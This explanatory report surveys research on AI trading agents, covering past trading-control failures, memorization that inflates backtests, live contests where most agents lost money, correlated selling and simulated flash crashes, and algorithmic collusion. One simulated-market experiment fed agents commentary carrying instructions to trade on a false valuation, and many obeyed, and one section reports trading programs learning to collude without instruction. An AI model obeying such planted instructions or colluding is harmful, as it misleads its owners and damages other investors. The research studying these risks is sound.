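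The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018, and internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. A software change requested in January 2021 accidentally switched off a check for duplicate orders. That May, one client's order produced more than a million smaller ones, at about 600 a second. As at Knight, a program kept sending orders after a change to its code had removed a safeguard. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect it because the disabled check could not raise an alert.

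Citigroup lost $48 million on the unwanted sales of 2 May. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, after 30% discounts for settling. Neither regulator estimated in its notice how much other investors lost by selling during the fall, or how much those who bought from Citigroup gained.

### Why were the errors so hard to contain?

Knight and Citigroup both had limits, but neither had one that would automatically stop the total from growing too large. Citigroup's hard block of $2 billion applied to each stock separately. With 349 stocks in the basket, the block could in theory have let through an order worth almost $700 billion.

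A limit on the total has to be fairly tight as well. After the error, Citigroup gave the London desk the same $4 billion block as New York. This would have stopped the $444 billion order, but an order 50 times the intended size would have passed, at $2.9 billion. Citigroup therefore also cut the limit for each share to $250 million and added a hard block on orders that were very large compared with normal trading in a share. A limit can also be too tight, because a block that often stops genuine orders gives traders a reason to ask for a higher limit.

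More alerts would probably not have helped either firm. Knight's staff generally didn't read emails like the 97 they received. The covering desk responsible for Citigroup's 284 alerts usually monitored outside clients' orders, and it did not act on the alerts. A single alert that stopped trading until a named person responded would have been more useful, and it would have shortened the search for the cause. Knight's technicians tried to repair the software before disconnecting it, and Citigroup's covering desk did not at first connect the market's fall with the firm's own orders.

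Such controls would have done little to prevent the market's fall after the false tweet. The market could fall without any single firm selling an unusual amount, and each seller may have stayed well within its own limits. Prices recovered because accurate information reached the market, which took a little over two minutes.

These cases can't show how often trading controls fail, because an error that a firm stops in time rarely leads to a public investigation. The hard blocks that removed $248 billion from Citigroup's order would have attracted no attention if they had stopped the entire order.

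### Were language-model agents involved?

None of these disruptions involved a language-model agent. Knight's fault was in conventional code, and Citigroup's began with a person and passed through a program that split orders by a fixed method. The false tweet came years before such agents existed. The three cases are therefore not direct evidence of how likely an agent is to disrupt a market, and they don't show whether one has done so since brokers began opening accounts to agents in 2026.

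A disruption caused by AI agents could be harder to trace than Knight's or Citigroup's errors, which regulators could reconstruct because each took place inside one large firm that kept detailed records. If a false report led thousands of customers' agents to sell, each order would be small and look like any other in the order book. Investigators would need to know which orders came from agents and what each agent had read before it traded. The broker might have some records of this, the company that runs the model might have others, and some might exist only on the customer's computer.

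## How well do AI agents trade?

Most published evidence that language-model agents can trade profitably comes from backtests, in which researchers run a strategy on past prices and calculate what it would have earned. Since 2025, agents have also traded in live markets, some with real money, and most have lost money.

### Why backtests flatter language models

A backtest is fair only if the strategy can't use information from the future. This is easy to ensure for a fixed rule, because the program is given only the prices up to each day. But a language model's training text may describe what happened next. If that text runs to 2024, it includes many articles about how Nvidia's shares soared in 2023, and the model can draw on them when a researcher gives it the prices of January 2023 and asks whether to buy Nvidia.

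Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured how much this matters. They tested five published trading systems, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared results from two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts returns for risk:

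Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ volatility

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to volatility, which is how much returns vary. The systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the period after the training cutoff, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

Two periods can differ in more than the market's return, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But Li and colleagues also found more direct signs of memory. They gave GPT-4o and two other models a quiz of 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. The models averaged above 85% on every type of question. When the researchers altered the news and prices that the five trading systems received, between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

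Newer models have also memorized past prices. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

Researchers often hide company names and dates to keep models from using their memory of later events, but models can work out some of them from small clues, according to research reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work either. A more reliable method is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. In one study, such a model reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. Ren and colleagues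 infer that at least 54% to 62% of the ordinary models' apparent ability to predict returns was genuine. Memory therefore inflates backtest results a great deal, but it may not fully account for them.

Getting the timing of news wrong in a test can also create a false profit. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade. But 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before anyone could have read them. Once he used the time of publication and the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

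Many studies don't show that they avoided such problems. Of the 80 studies of trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, only 50 reported keeping the test period separate in time from the data used to build the system, and only 47 stated their trading costs.

### Skill or a rising market?

An agent can also look skilled because it owned shares while the market rose. If the market gains 20%, an agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash earns 10% without any skill. Researchers therefore calculate alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the market and common investment styles.

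Wang ran six models through three periods of US share trading: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year across 91 runs, and Wang could not distinguish any single run's alpha from luck. A single run is a weak test, because its alpha would have had to be about 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck. Individual trades did about as well as buying or selling a random share from the same sector on the same day.

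In 2020 the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%. In 2026 the best model gained 8.1% on average, less than a fund that tracks the S&P 500 (12.1%) or a simple rule that follows price trends (19.0%).

In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a contest that runs each model once can't reliably rank the models. The models tested were small or medium-sized, and stronger ones might do better.

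*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Klement (2026) reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that Qwen 3.6 Plus, the best of the ten, gained 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the index gained 36.9%. According to Wang, the study attributes most of the agents' returns to the market and to investment styles.

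### Two fleets of agents

Live trading avoids the problem of memorization, because future prices can't be in a model's training data. The largest live record comes from DX Research Group, which runs its own trading platforms. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these platforms.

On the first platform, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, each with an agent that ran on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that often begin as jokes and have no business behind them. The median account ended with 49.2% of its stake, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Users as a group withdrew 92% of what they deposited, which suggests that larger accounts or a few big winners did much better than the typical account.

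The market was hard to make money in. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought a token and sold it at the same price lost about 4.5%. The platform also eliminated the weakest token from time to time, and at one point almost half the active agents bought the same token within an hour. People might have lost just as much under these conditions, but there were no human traders to compare the agents with.

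The second platform does allow a comparison with ordinary traders. From June to August 2026, more than 500 agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire and allow leverage. Most made simulated trades at live prices, without real money. In the four days to 15 August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange that supplied the prices. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the traders' accounts.

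The comparison covers only 353 of the agents' trades, and trades opened on the same day tend to win or lose together, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Barton and colleagues also took the human traders from the exchange's leaderboard, where successful traders may be overrepresented. But the simulation was easier for the agents than a real market, because their orders never moved the price. The agents still lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

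Barton and colleagues built both platforms, so they have an interest in how the results look. But the results are unflattering, and the researchers list three earlier claims they had to withdraw. It's unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere, because both fleets traded mainly cryptocurrencies and nearly all the agents ran on Qwen models, which were mostly not the strongest available.

A stronger model might not have helped much. The researchers gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 situations recorded on the second platform and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude was more consistent: when it had to make a trade, it changed its choice in 35% of repeated tests, compared with 90% to 95% for two Qwen models. But the whole test cost $204 with Claude and $8 with the cheaper Qwen model. Because the test used replays, it doesn't show what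 Claude would have earned in live trading.

### What determined how much risk the agents took?

With leverage of 5 times, a 20% fall in price wipes out a trader's whole stake. The exchange liquidates the position, or forcibly closes it, shortly before that point. Careful traders therefore use less leverage on volatile assets.

The agents on the second platform didn't do this. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving before the agent traded:

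| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 times | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 times | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 times | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 times | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 times | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5 times | 4.3% | −0.98% |

If each hour's move is independent of the last, the typical daily move is about 4.9 times the hourly one (the square root of 24), or 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the wildest. A 20% fall within a day would be extraordinary in the calmest group but only a little over twice the typical move in the wildest. To keep the same risk in both groups, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 times to about 0.9 times, which means not borrowing at all.

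The leverage depended largely on settings outside the model. Users chose their agent's risk tolerance on a scale from 1 to 5, and each step up added about 0.4 to its leverage. If a user named a figure in the written instructions, the agent usually stayed close to it. Market conditions and recent profits had much less influence.

Settings also largely explained which positions were liquidated. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions, none of which were liquidated.

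Even the layout of the screen affected what the agents bought. They received a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Since the two differed little otherwise, this is good evidence that the list caused the difference.

The developers also tried to make the agents more careful by having them state their liquidation distance, which is how far the price could move against them before liquidation. Agents stated it for 45% of the positions they opened, but those positions were no smaller, and 5.8% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state it when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

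An automatic order worked better than a reminder. The researchers calculated that closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, or about $20 on a $5,000 position. Most of the improvement came from preventing very large losses. None of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable, so better limits reduced losses but did not help the agents predict prices.

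Leading models can also take too much risk without such settings. The investment firm Elm Wealth gave four of them historical front pages of the Wall Street Journal and had them bet on how markets reacted. Claude did better than human players in 76% of sessions, as Hong (2026) reported in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*. That score may partly reflect memory, because the training data could include the market's reaction on those days. The models' average bets on shares were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a 9% move against the bet loses more than all of the capital, and US shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

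### Contests with real money

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 began in October 2025. Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days without human help. All six received the same instructions and only numerical data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

In a trading tournament between six AI models, Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, according to Sina's *Putting Large AI Models into Real Financial Markets* (2026). The other four lost money, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 down 31%, Grok 4 down 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro down 57% and GPT-5 down 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for these four, with each down more than 40%.

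One of Claude's trades shows how quickly luck could change the ranking. With about $10,300 in its account, Claude bought $67,000 of Bitcoin futures. Bitcoin rose less than 3% within 16 hours, and the position gained about $1,800, or 18% of the account. If the price had fallen 1.5%, a preset order would have closed the position at a loss of about $1,000. Nof1 warned that early success might be luck, and found that seemingly trivial changes to the instructions altered how the models traded.

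In the next round, in late 2025, eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of US technology shares. Each model entered four contests with different rules, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the models together lost about a third of the money in two weeks. Grok 4.20 had the best result, making 158 trades in one contest. Qwen, which had won the first round with only 43 trades, made 1,418 in that same contest and did not repeat its success.

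Researchers have also tested AI agents on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60% chance. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money, and the models that did more research did no better.

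The same six models lost only 1.1% on average in four weeks on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts. One of them broke even by not trading. Grok 4.20 was right on 71% of its settled bets and still lost almost 2%. Profit depends on the price of each contract as well as the success rate. At 80 cents per contract, a trader who is right 71% of the time loses an average of about 9 cents on each.

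The results were more mixed in currency trading. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models started with $100,000 each and traded at live prices for six weeks, mostly in currencies. Qwen gained 9.9%, DeepSeek lost 15.1%, and GPT-5.4 stayed close to its starting balance. In options trading, *LiveOption* (2026) found that typical returns were negative in every task.

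The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests of this kind. At least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two, ThinkAdvisor reported. Chance alone would usually produce a profitable model in every contest, because if eight models each had an independent 50% chance of a profit, at least one would make money more than 99% of the time.

These contests are better evidence about simple agents than about the best possible ones. Most lasted only weeks, and the agents lacked the private data and cheap execution of a large hedge fund. The newest models that took part date from early 2026. There may also be successful agents that nobody outside their firm knows about, as Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. A firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep quiet,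 but outsiders can't distinguish its silence from that of a firm whose agent failed.

### Why do people delegate without a demonstrated edge?

There is little direct evidence about users' motives, but convenience is probably one. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its accounts to AI assistants in August 2026. Its product chief told Hong that preparing an order takes "just a few prompts", but the bank has a commercial interest in promoting the feature.

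An agent can be useful without beating the market if its owner has a plan and wants it carried out. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions, to hold 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average, and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9 points.

On DX's first platform, 41% of the 87 owners who used only the settings and never chatted with their agent made a profit, compared with 16% of all accounts. These owners may have been more experienced, so the figures don't prove that settings work better than conversation.

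Other users may believe they have found an edge when they haven't. In an essay published by Interactive Brokers, a trader recalls being "seduced" by backtesting into thinking that something easy could "solve trading". He argues that language models make the easy part even easier, but the hard part is explaining who loses money on the other side of a trade and why they will keep losing it. Public contests may encourage the same mistake, because someone always tops the leaderboard. Many organisers also have something to sell. Nof1's main business, for example, is a system that lets private investors build their own trading agents.

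People have also long delegated trading to human managers, although most actively managed funds lag behind the market. Many people who now use an agent might have lost money trading for themselves, as almost half of the Hyperliquid traders did in the week Barton and colleagues examined. Delegation would then cost them little, unless the agent took more risk than they would have. The agents in that comparison held positions about four times as large, relative to their accounts, as the human traders did.

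## Would many AI traders act alike?

An agent that misjudges a share's value may lose its owner money, but it barely moves the price, because other traders make different mistakes and many of these cancel out. If thousands of agents make the same mistake at once, however, their orders all push the price the same way.

AI traders could act alike through herding, which means following others' trades instead of one's own information. Correlated behaviour is broader and covers traders acting alike for any reason, including a shared model or shared news, even if none of them watches the others. The hedge funds that lost money together in August 2007 may be an example, since similar methods had led them to own similar shares. In experiments, language models mostly herd less than people, but their decisions can still be strongly correlated.

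### Why errors may not cancel out

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its value. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, this part is an order to buy, which corrects the price. The other part is everything the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to an analyst's opinion. This part can push the price away from the asset's value, so it works like an error in the market even when it isn't a mistake.

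Let s² be the variance of one agent's error, which measures how widely the error varies. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of N errors contains N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average error = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − r)s²/N towards zero but doesn't change r·s², which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor. They measured s² as 0.021 and the floor as 0.010, so r is about 0.48. For 100 agents, the formula gives 0.011/100 + 0.010 = 0.01011. If the errors were independent, the result would be 0.021/100 = 0.00021, about 48 times smaller.

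| Number of agents | Variance with correlated errors | Variance with independent errors | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01011 | 0.00021 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100011 | 0.0000021 | 4,762 |

The variance for the 100 correlated agents is 48 times that for independent ones, but variance is a squared quantity, so their typical error is about seven times as large. The table also implies that no number of these agents would average out errors better than about two independent traders (0.021 ÷ 0.010 = 2.1). The researchers checked the formula only on groups of two to eight models, so the figures for larger groups are calculations.

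Further evidence comes from a study of a prediction market, cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). It found that ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

### When agreement helps and when it hurts

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's answers over five attempts, removed its response to the gap and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of capability had more similar errors. Sharing a developer had no clear effect on the similarity, so a market with many AI providers could be less diverse than it looks.

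Seven models are a small sample, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could strongly affect the result. Averaging five attempts also removes some of the randomness in a model's answers, which makes the models look more alike than their individual orders would. That randomness can be large. In the replay tests by Barton and colleagues, each of two Qwen models rarely made the same choice all three times it faced the same situation.

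Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced the random traders, prices followed the true value more closely. With only AI agents trading, the gap between price and true value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but left the largest gap because it traded the most cautiously.

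Agreement was useful here because every agent received a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value. In another experiment, the researchers added eight pieces of commentary to what each agent read in every round. All eight said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. An agent that believed this would treat an estimate of $120 as roughly $92 to $96 and sell at $100 when it should have bought.

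Adding more agents then had the opposite effect, moving prices further from the true value. With only AI agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the commentary was neutral, every order the agents placed pushed the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

The commentary contained instructions for the models, so this experiment partly tests whether they obey. The random traders also read nothing, so they could not be misled. People who saw eight analysts agree might have sold too. But the experiment shows that the same tendency to agree can make a market more or less accurate, depending on what the agents read.

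### Do language models follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment that had used 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader sees the price, all earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

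In one version, the models bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where the price reacted less to each trade, the figures were 97% and 51%. The professionals made the same trade regardless of their hint in 19% of decisions in the first version and 12% in the second. The models did this in 9% and 0% of decisions, and when they did, they always traded against the crowd.

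The models did not necessarily judge better than the people. They often ignored the information in earlier trades. One agent bought at a price of 15.52 despite a bad hint, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. But the price was that low because other traders had sold, probably after bad hints of their own.

In the version with the slower price, herding (following the crowd) would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models never did it. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms would want that extra profit, so agents they tune for trading may herd more than those in the basic experiment.

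Language models have also produced smaller price bubbles than people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded an asset for 30 rounds. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.70 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so the asset was worth 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14. Prices were typically within 1 of this value when the traders were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. In 19 markets of human traders, the average price typically differed from this value by about 21.

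But markets of GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 agents formed bubbles, though much smaller ones than human traders do. One of three markets that mixed six models also formed a bubble. All of these models, like those in the herding experiment, are well behind the best available in late 2026.

Henning and colleagues also found less variety in the models' trading strategies than in people's. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, report the same about forecasts. They had six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents predict a price for 50 rounds. In one type of market, the predictions themselves largely set the price:

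price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

If everyone predicts 60, the price stays near 60. If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5, so a forecast that is 10 too high looks almost right. When forecasts vary, high and low errors can offset each other. The less they vary, the more likely a shared mistake is to produce a price that seems to confirm it. In these markets, the agents' prices did eventually move towards 60, but slowly.

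### How agents can act alike without herding

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, so agents that relied on their hints made different trades. In a real market, many agents may have no private information. If a thousand agents run on the same model and read the same headline, all of them may sell even if each ignores what the others do. The price then falls just as it would if they had herded. Agents can therefore herd less and still trade more alike, because ignoring the crowd keeps trades varied only if the agents' information and reasoning also vary.

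Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how copies of a model can make the same error without imitating one another. In the main experiment, good hints were white and bad hints were blue. The researchers changed good hints to red and bad hints to green, the reverse of the usual meaning, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro mostly handled the change, so a market with a mix of models would have avoided some of the damage.

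Different models can also share a bias. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites research in which the sentiment scores of two leading models had a correlation of 0.78. The same research found that language models extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as people do. Agents with this bias would tend to buy after the same rises and sell after the same falls.

### Clustering with real money

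On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts (45%) on DX's memecoin platform bought the same token within an hour. They made 441 purchases in the peak minute. Barton and colleagues explain that every account ran the same Qwen model, which made a decision about every five minutes and chose from at most 12 tokens.

This is the clearest case of agents clustering with real money, but its cause is uncertain. The agents may have chosen the same token because they shared a model, saw the same market data, or had similar instructions from their owners. They may also have bought because the price was already rising. People rush into memecoins too, and the platform had no human traders for comparison.

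The agents' portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks. Barton and colleagues measured the overlap between two accounts as the number of tokens that both held, divided by the number that at least one of them held. Two accounts with four tokens each would score 0.33 if they shared two tokens and 0.60 if they shared three. The average rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of this increase may have occurred simply because the platform kept eliminating tokens, which left fewer to choose from.

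The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. These may be quite ordinary, because the agents made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. Also, 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying and others were selling.

On DX's second platform, where agents traded futures, about 78% of the agents' new positions were bets that a price would rise, compared with about 60% of the human traders' positions. Part of the clustering came from the software around the model. This software showed the agents up to nine assets, those with the largest gains, losses and trading volumes. These assets accounted for 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Even agents running on different models could crowd into the same assets if their software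 displays the same list.

### How many agents can cause a crash?

Wang and Saxena tested how many agents it takes to turn a shared reaction into a crash. They first gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares and a range of recent prices. In half the cases, they added an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation into the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

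Without the headline, the models differed much more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought after a fall.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that followed these measured reactions. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each simulation 50 times. With DeepSeek's reactions, the false headline had these results:

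| Number of agents | Share of runs with a flash crash |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

A short calculation shows why the risk rises so steeply. If 200 agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, they sell 250 shares a second. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so the price has to fall by about $3 before they buy as fast as the agents sell. Wang and Saxena also assumed that liquidity dries up when prices swing, as it did in 2010, which increases the fall from $3 to more than $5 in most runs. Without that assumption, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did.

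The agents need to sell at nearly the same time to cause a crash. Varying their timing or personalities raised the number of agents needed but did not remove the danger. When the researchers gave the agents different decision cycles, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Giving the agents five different investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, cut the crash rate with 200 agents from 92% to 4%, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time.

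Mixing the three models made no difference to the headline crash with 200 agents, because all three usually sell on the headline. It did help in a simulated crash like that of 2010, which didn't start with a headline. Prices fell by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 12.8% with 400 agents divided among the three models. A third of the agents in the mixed group ran on Luna, which doesn't sell just because the price has fallen. Using several models therefore helps only when they react differently to an event.

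These numbers apply to a thinly traded share, where selling $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and react the same way. The simulation also leaves out many traders who might step in, such as arbitrageurs who notice that the headline is false.

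### Would more AI providers make the market safer?

Kohli modeled AI agents that manage the savings of many clients. The simulated agents follow mathematical rules, and their opinions are as strongly correlated as other studies found in real language models. Prices are based on the returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022.

The model includes a formula for how many independent investors a very large number of agents amounts to:

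effective number = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the part of an agent's opinion that comes from the client's own circumstances, and c is how much of the rest all models have in common. H measures how concentrated the AI industry is. It is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, so it equals 1 if one company has the whole market. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With c at 0.48 and h at 0.4, the effective number is 2.0. With countless small providers, that number would rise only to about 3.5.

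Kohli took c from Ross and colleagues, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier result of about two traders. The value of h is an assumption, and a higher value would give a larger effective number.

Even so, adding providers did not reduce market-wide selling in the simulation. The agents' opinions were mostly about which shares to own, so an agent that sold one share usually bought another. The sales that lowered the whole market came mainly from automatic safety rules. Half the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a loss of 15%. Because these rules responded to the same market, many agents sold at once, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

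Kohli measured the damage as the fall in the market that agents' trades cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. If agents manage 5% of the market, the fall is about 1.4%. The changes that Kohli tried altered that fall as follows:

| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---:|
| Ten equally large AI providers | No measurable effect |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger |
| Random variation in each agent's forecasts | Up to 12% larger |
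| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping agents' trading on days when they trade heavily | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different settings for their safety rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients. By contrast, random variation in the forecasts caused enough extra trading that it could cost clients more than 2% a year. Different settings were the best remedy when safety rules responded to volatility, and slower trading was best when they responded to losses.

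Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three changes in place. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached their lowest point.

Having more providers helped when something went wrong at only one of them. Prices fell by about 1.05% when a provider serving 80% of agents gave them a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days, and by 0.19% when the provider was one of ten equal-sized providers. If the same false view reached every provider's agents, having more providers made no difference.

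Kohli's finding that shared opinions do little harm to the whole market depends on what those opinions are about. If many language models concluded that most shares were about to fall, their agents would sell everything at once, as they did in the test with the falsely pessimistic view. Kohli's market model also leaves out traders who would buy when agents push prices too low, or who would sell first because they expect the agents to sell. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the general conclusion that identical safety rules can be as dangerous as identical opinions.

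### What central banks plan to test

*Project Logos* describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will manage portfolios in it, and the project will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It will look for conditions that make the agents act more or less alike, especially under stress. BIS also plans to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

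BIS intends to produce a working prototype and a report. It listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and appears not to have published results since.

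## Can AI traders learn to collude or manipulate prices?

Traders who collude act alike in a way that raises their own profits at other people's expense. By contrast, agents that all sell on the same false headline may well lose money together. Economists and competition authorities have generally assumed that people need to communicate to sustain collusion. In simulations, programs that learn by trial and reward have sustained it without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

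The first well-known results on collusion by AI came from product pricing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues showed that competing programs could learn to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut its price. Collusion is harder in a securities market because traders don't see who placed which order and random trades constantly move the price.

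### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a new asset appears every round and pays out its true value at the end, like an option on its last day. Two programs know that value before they trade. They deal with three other kinds of participant:

- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
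- Price-based investors ignore news about the asset, and buy when it is cheaper than its long-run average value and sell when it is dearer.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price.

Suppose the asset is worth $100 on average, but both programs know that this round's contract will pay $112. Every 100 contracts they buy raise the price by $1. Leaving random orders aside, their profits depend on how much each of them buys:

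| First program buys | Second program buys | Price | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 400 | 300 | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
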